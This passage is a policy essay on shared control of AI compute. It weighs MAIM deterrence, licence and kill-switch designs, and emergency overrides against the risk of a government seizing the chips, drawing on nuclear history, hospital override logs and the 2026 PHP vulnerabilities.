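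*The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980) argues that disarmament can make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground, and a country needs 50 surviving missiles to retaliate. If each side has 200 missiles, 100 survive a surprise attack. If a treaty cuts each side to 20, only ten survive, which is too few to retaliate, so striking first becomes tempting.

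Governed compute could have the same problem. Inspectors could watch one enormous site more easily than twenty small ones, but a single raid on that site could seize or destroy all the chips.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to be tempted to act before a rival gets too far ahead, and want to turn that temptation into a system of deterrence. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals could begin by covertly spoiling training runs and go as far as physically attacking data centres. Under the proposal, states would make clear in advance how they would escalate. The paper also raises the idea of joint off-switches, which would let states stop a project without attacking it.

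Critics have doubted almost every part of this, including whether anyone could carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), had already responded to this objection, saying that frontier AI is easy to sabotage. They argue that data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most companies' security is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

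States would also need to know how much progress their rivals had made. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal admits. Another critic, David Abecassis, says the dangerous stage might last only days or weeks if AI began to improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. They also think a threat can work without a precise red line, as American threats meant to deter cyberattacks on the power grid seem to.

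Both objections are weaker when the target is a seized data centre. Rivals would know where it was and have far fewer sites to deal with, and soldiers at the gate would be a much clearer red line than a stage of AI research. Rivals would have none of these advantages against a covert bypass.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem. A state that stops its AI programme because of the threat loses about as much as it would if its rivals carried the threat out, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would still slow the state down, and that protecting its projects would cost money and reveal its intentions. This seems only a partial answer. Shared control deals with the problem better, because a government that keeps the agreement goes on using its share of the chips and loses them only if it breaks the rules.

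Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM would make both sides nervous. Each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough that it might not recognise, and might start a war by mistake. He calls the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He adds that peace during the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM rests on a standing threat to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja think the tension comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. *Against racing to AGI* partly supports this view, as it predicts that escalation risks will rise both under deterrence and in a race. It also predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary as hardware and methods improve.

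Analysts also disagree about how frightened states would be. Some critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that either the United States or China could get decisively ahead, because they are probably only months apart. Two contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also address the question. Fearon, who wrote the 1995 article, thinks that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a country with well-protected nuclear forces, so there is less reason to attack a rival that gets it first. Karl Mueller replies in effect that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts, but he adds that China might prefer to let the Americans go first and copy them.

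Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war over AI unlikely. They think a state with a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely to attack to keep it than other states are to attack to prevent one. If they are right, the keyholders should worry less about the bombing of a locked data centre and more about what its new owner might do once the chips are running.

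Mazarr wants the United States and China to replace threats with promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to make their own programmes harder to disable by dispersing, hiding and defending them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting the pace of AI progress. This approach might calm relations between the two countries, but it conflicts with shared control, because a government that has lawfully dispersed and hidden its chips is also better prepared to keep them after seizing them.

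### A veto instead of a bomb

In the flexHEG proposal, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could have the power to disable much of the others' AI compute through operating licences, without a physical attack. They compare this to MAIM but call it "less explosive". They don't expect states to use the veto often, but it would give a state that was falling behind leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology.

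Such a veto could ease the commitment problem. In the earlier example, the state falling behind attacks because its rival's promise will be worthless in two months. If it could still switch off the rival's chips then, the rival would still have a reason to keep the promise. Refusing a signature is also easier to undo than an air raid, because the chips are undamaged and the keyholders can sign the next day if the alarm turns out to be false.

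Aarne and Petrie point out that states with strong armies that are falling behind in AI may be tempted to use those armies while they still can, a pressure that shared control would relieve. For the same reason, these states may prefer to demand a guarantee early, before their bargaining power shrinks. But a veto helps them only while the lock holds, so the temptation to attack would return if a rival came close to bypassing it.

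Expiring permissions also make a cheating state's veto more dangerous. By refusing to sign the next update, it could lock down everyone else's chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie consider letting some of the approvers extend the old update without the rest. But if one signature were enough, a state could secretly extend the old update for itself. If three blocs shared control and two signatures were needed, two blocs could combine to threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that expired chips could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses, such as running approved models, instead of stopping completely. A government afraid of being locked out would then have less to lose by waiting, but they expect the fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

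### Expiry dates and the best day to seize

Aarne and Petrie do not work out how expiry dates would affect when a government would seize the chips, so the comparison below is an inference from Fearon's and Schelling's ideas. It assumes the government has already decided to seize the chips and wants as many days as possible before they lock.

If quarterly licences all expire together, a government that is certain of the next renewal can simply wait for it and seize the chips the day after, with 90 days left. If it isn't certain, it has to compare the R days left now with the chance r that the keyholders will renew. Waiting gives it 90r days on average, so it does better to move now if

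R > 90r

If renewal is 90% likely, only in the first nine days after a renewal does a government gain more by acting at once than by waiting for the next one. If renewal is 50% likely, this holds for the first 45 days, and if it is 10% likely, for all but the last nine. An unpopular government that hears talk of refusal therefore has a reason to act almost at once. Keyholders can reduce this risk by threatening refusal only for bad behaviour, so that a government that behaves can be confident of renewal. It also helps to keep ordinary trade disputes from raising doubts about the licence.

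Staggering the licences' expiry dates means that no single day is best for seizing the chips, but it also gives the government warning if the keyholders refuse to sign. If a ninetieth of the licences end each day, about 99% of the chips are still running on the first day of a refusal, and the government can seize them before they stop. With a single expiry date, keyholders who kept quiet until the last day could leave the government with only idle chips to seize.

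An immediate kill switch comes closest to Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar. The keyholders can stop the chips if they act first, but the government can keep them running if it cuts the cables before then. Suppose a government values normal use of the chips at 10, a seizure and the quarrel that follows at 4, and losing the chips at 0. It will cut the cables if it thinks the chance of the chips being switched off is above 60%. The keyholders know this, and may press the switch when they see the government getting nervous. In the project that MacAskill described for Forethought, nine leaders would have access to the switches. If any of them could act alone, and each had a 1% chance a year of pressing in error, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be almost 9% a year.

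| Arrangement | Most running time after a seizure | Pressure to move early |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly licences with one expiry date | 90 days | Strong after a renewal, or whenever the government expects a refusal |
| Quarterly licences, staggered | 45 days on average | Weak until the first refusal, then strong |
| Kill switch alone | Unlimited if the government blocks the signal | Strong on both sides in any crisis |
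| Kill switch with a daily licence | About one day | Weak, because blocking the signal gains so little |

Daily licences look best here, with or without the switch, because they leave little to gain by acting quickly. But with daily licences, a broken connection could stop a hospital's or a bank's AI within a day. Keyholders who chose them would have to be very reliable, or governments would start to see the licence itself as a threat.

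### The case that a lock buys calm

The opposite view is that a lock calms a crisis because nobody has to act on the first day. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, written in 1960, Schelling argued for weapons that could survive an attack, so that a false alarm would not force anyone to fire. He also thought that rivals could cooperate on this without trusting each other. His *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), a reprint of an essay from the same period, treats measures against surprise attack as a way for enemies to improve their military position together. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state would need time to replace its governed chips, which also supports this view.

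Whether outsiders use that time or strike early depends largely on whether they could still strike later. Suppose an attack on day 1 has an 80% chance of stopping the government. Outsiders could instead try sanctions for 50 days, with a 40% chance that the government gives up, and attack only if it doesn't. If the later attack would succeed 70% of the time, waiting is clearly better, because the government ends up with working chips in 18% of cases rather than 20%, and in 40% of cases no attack is needed. But if the government spends those 50 days building air defences and moving chips, and the later attack succeeds only 30% of the time, waiting leaves it with working chips in 42% of cases.

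These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. Iraq was still years from being able to build a bomb when Israel attacked in June. Israel would have had less reason to attack then if it had thought it could bomb the reactor just as safely in December.

Uncertainty about how long the lock will hold shortens the time a rival can safely wait. If engineers expect it to hold for 60 days, with a standard deviation of 15, the rival has to act by day 35 to be 95% sure of acting before the lock fails, and by day 25 to be 99% sure. Daily evidence that the chips are still idle, such as heat readings from the site, would let it wait longer. But it would still need forces ready to strike soon after the chips started running, and the government that had seized the chips would see those forces waiting.

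## Emergency overrides and the cost of waiting

A lock that slows a government after a seizure also slows anyone with a lawful and urgent reason to use the chips. An *emergency override* is a rule or device that lets someone use governed compute before the keyholders give their normal approval. It would spare lawful users the wait, but a usurper could use it too. If designers don't include one, people who fear being locked out may make their own, as the US Air Force seems to have done with its nuclear missiles.

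### Eight zeros

In the 1960s, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had coded locks installed on the Minuteman missiles. According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the locks to 00000000. The launch checklist required crews to check that nobody had dialled in anything else. McNamara learned this from Blair decades later and was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

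The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own documents. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The manual's launch checklist has a step for turning the enable switch but none for entering a code. That step first appears in the 1978 edition. Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 describes removing the enable code from the launch centres so that crews would receive it only with a launch order.

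The passage Blair quotes from the history doesn't give the old code, so the evidence for the zeros is the manual and the memories of former crew members. But the passage does confirm that until 1977 crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles, and a random code would have been no safer if every crew had it.

These locks were in the launch system, whereas a permissive action link is inside the weapon. Bellovin (2004) points out in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair's article confuses the two.

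Commanders had a serious reason to put availability first. Blair (2014) describes secret studies which found that a few Soviet weapons could kill America's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. A code kept only in Washington might have been lost in such an attack. Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, adds that senior generals disliked President Kennedy and took the order for locks as a sign that he distrusted them.

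Bellovin credits Blair's complaints to Congress with getting real codes into use. According to the command's history, the reason was instead staffing. The Air Force, which had disabled the lock, wanted fewer crews. That meant letting one of the two officers on duty sleep, so it needed a working lock to stop the other from launching alone.

Operators of governed compute could do much the same without touching the hardware. They might persuade keyholders to sign very long licences, or to let software sign every renewal automatically, and the lock on the chips would then no longer stop anyone.

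### When exceptions become routine

Hospitals have years of data on overrides. Most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, but a doctor may need a stranger's medical record at once. Lillian Røstad's thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is too unpredictable for strict rules and that availability matters more than privacy in a crisis.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system and concluded that its exceptions were too common to be considered exceptions. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007) report in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference* that about a quarter of all accesses were exceptions, mostly in certain wards. The log was too big to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave were uninformative.

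Røstad later examined a month of logs from eight Norwegian hospitals, which had a general override for ordinary needs that the rules had not foreseen and a separate one for emergencies. Staff used the general override 54,096 times, or for 17% of all accesses, and the emergency override 67 times (reported in Hystad, 2014, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*). Emergency access typically requires a reason and a password, expires after a set time, and opens only part of the record at once. Under Norwegian guidelines, hospitals should also follow up every use. These obstacles probably kept emergency use down, but staff also had an easier override, so the figures don't prove that obstacles alone would keep an override rare.

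Portuguese law lets only certain specialists read genetic reports, so a hospital in Porto set up its system to warn other staff about the law and ask for a reason when they tried to open one. *Log analysis of human computer interactions regarding Break The Glass accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) counted 5,608 attempts by these staff between May 2009 and December 2012. They went ahead in 55% of cases and gave up in 45%. Nearly all of those who gave up closed the browser, so some may have mistaken the warning for an error and tried again.

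Forty percent of those who went ahead chose "urgency" from the list of reasons. The person who used the override most gave that reason for 134 of 137 accesses. Each access may have been urgent, but a reviewer can't tell from a reason chosen from a list.

Software can help reviewers. In a trial at Oslo's hospitals that Hystad describes, a program scored about 7.3 million accesses and marked 150 as especially unusual. Managers pursued 29 of them. But logging can also deter people from reading what they should. In one Norwegian survey, 5.1% of respondents said they had at least once left something unread that they should have read, because the log would record it.

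People sometimes use an override because the normal route is slow. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of studies of automated medicine cabinets, found that many hospitals had problems with staff using overrides more often than necessary. Queues encouraged nurses to take shortcuts, and one suggested remedy was for doctors to write prescriptions on time.

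### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Keyholders would face emergencies too, some with very little time to act. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a way to take over machines that use PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, says that a small group then kept the method secret for about ten weeks while preparing a fix that changed around 200 files.

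*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had found out by 17 October, the date of the first known attempt. Details leaked on 20 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) records that PHP's maintainers had scheduled the fix for 14:00 UTC the next day. Meanwhile, owners took hundreds of websites offline, and the internet company Cloudflare put up temporary protections. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) quotes a security analyst who was watching attackers try out tools written with AI. None had succeeded yet, but the analyst didn't expect that to last.

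It is unclear how much harm the rush prevented. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged on 30 October that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, the headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an attack that "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether defenders had overreacted.

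A compute lock might not have delayed these defenders. They needed to run a finished model, not train a new one, so an ordinary operating licence would have been enough unless it expired that week. A rule requiring special approval for, say, using a powerful model to search for security flaws would have delayed them, but not attackers with ungoverned chips. If approval took 48 hours, researchers who applied in August would have lost two days out of ten weeks. Defenders who applied on the evening of 20 October would have got an answer more than a day after the fix came out, and mass attacks began shortly after the fix.

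People caused much longer delays than any such rule would have. An audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. In *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the PHP Foundation explains that its security team worked by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, the engineer who had reported the flaw writes that three teams independently turned it into a working attack within six weeks in 2026. If colleagues who wanted the same thing took that long to agree, governments that distrust each other may take even longer when they all have to sign an urgent permission.

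### Ways to shorten the wait, and how to abuse them

One remedy is to require fewer signatures to extend existing rules than to adopt new ones. In the basic flexHEG configuration that Aarne and Petrie describe, every approver must sign a new set of rules, but a majority could extend the current set. No single approver could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

A majority is also easier for a usurper to obtain. Suppose there are five approvers, including the government that hosts the chips. In ordinary times, each of the other four has a 90% chance of signing on time. After a seizure, each has a 30% chance of giving in to pressure to sign. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the four act independently.

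| | All five must sign | Three of five must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times: chance that the licence lapses by accident | 34% | 0.4% |
| After a seizure: chance that the government gets its extension | 0.8% | 35% |

A government with enough friendly approvers could still secretly extend the old rules for its own chips. Attestation could reveal this, unless the government claimed to have lost those chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting permissions, but the details need more research.

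Expired chips could also fall back on basic rules, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights because they would always allow computation on a small enough scale. If the rules also allowed approved models, a hospital could keep using its AI during a dispute between keyholders, but so could the secret police. Keyholders could limit the fallback to a fifth of the chips, but a government that had seized the data centre would decide who used them, and it might not give the hospital priority.

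Keyholders could instead use a veto to stop only the chips used to develop AI, while the chips that run finished models kept working under rules that prevented research. Calif's researchers could have kept working through such a veto. This would protect well against a government that still needed a stronger model, but poorly against one that already had the model it wanted. A government planning a seizure could also move chips from research to deployment beforehand, or pass off research as ordinary use. Disguised research may be hard to spot, since running AI agents is an increasingly large part of AI research.

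An override could suspend all these rules briefly without removing them. The Norwegian figures suggest making it inconvenient and following up every use. It also need not last longer than the normal approval takes. If keyholders need 48 hours to decide, the override can expire after 48 hours, when they will have approved or refused the work. The chip itself should enforce the limit and count each use of the override, because a government that has seized the building won't keep an honest log.

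The chips could announce each use of the override to all the keyholders, so a government that used it for a seizure would alert them. But the keyholders would have to take the announcements seriously. Suppose lawful users need the override twice a year, and a government uses it for a seizure once a century. Then only about one announcement in 200 would be of a seizure. At 200 lawful uses a year, it would be about one in 20,000, and the keyholders would soon stop reading the announcements.

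Even a brief override is useful to a usurper, since a government might spend the 48 hours having AI agents look for flaws in the lock. Review afterwards would hardly deter such a government, because a leader who seizes power can choose the reviewers.

### The price of 48 hours

The comparison below uses invented numbers and is only an illustration. It measures harm in units, each equal to the harm from one hour's delay in an emergency. It assumes that there are two emergencies a year and that a government attempts a seizure in one year out of 100. Without an override, each emergency response waits 48 hours for approval, which adds up to 96 units a year. With an override, each waits two hours, which adds up to four units a year.

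The broad override in the table is long and repeatable, so it raises the chance that a seizure succeeds from 30% to 45%. The narrow one lasts 48 hours, can be used only once a quarter, and alerts every keyholder, so it raises the chance to only 32%.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of waiting | Chance that a seizure succeeds | Total yearly cost if a successful seizure costs 10,000 | Total yearly cost if it costs 100,000 |
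|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 96 | 30% | 126 | 396 |
| Broad override | 4 | 45% | 49 | 454 |
| Narrow override | 4 | 32% | 36 | 324 |

The broad override is worth having only if a successful seizure costs less than about 61,000 units, and the narrow one only if it costs less than 460,000. If each hour of delay costs $10 million, these limits are about $610 billion and $4.6 trillion. On these numbers, if the permanent loss of a large democracy would cost more than $4.6 trillion, accepting slow repairs is better than having even the narrow override.

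More frequent emergencies would strengthen the case for an override. AI may well find dangerous flaws 20 times a year, and the broad override's limit would then be ten times as high. The narrow override's limit would just double, because that override works only four times a year. Keyholders could lift the cap on uses, but an override that people use 20 times a year starts to become routine. If the keyholders stopped paying attention, the narrow override could become almost as dangerous as the broad one.

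The estimate also gives every hour of delay equal weight. In the PHP case, an hour's delay in August mattered much less than an hour's delay after the leak. An on-call keyholder who could approve a request within two hours would prevent most of the harm from delay, without any override.

### Who declares the emergency

Leaders who attempt a self-coup usually declare an emergency, as President Yoon did when he imposed martial law in South Korea. If a president's declaration were enough to trigger the override, a president attempting a self-coup could use it to bypass the shared control meant to prevent one. Requiring the declaration to be lawful wouldn't help much, because courts may need months to decide whether it is, and a chip can't determine that itself.

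Somebody outside the government therefore has to agree that the emergency is real. Two foreign keyholders could each keep an official on duty day and night with the power to approve 48 hours of use. That would be much quicker than asking all nine cabinets, but a government could also deceive or threaten two officials more easily. The officials could reduce this risk by approving only a named task, such as testing a fix for PHP, on a limited number of chips.

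Keyholders could also approve some uses in advance. They might give known security teams a year's permission to use a small, fixed amount of compute for urgent repairs. A government would try to get its own people onto the list of approved teams, so the amount would have to be small enough that mistakenly approving some teams would do little harm.
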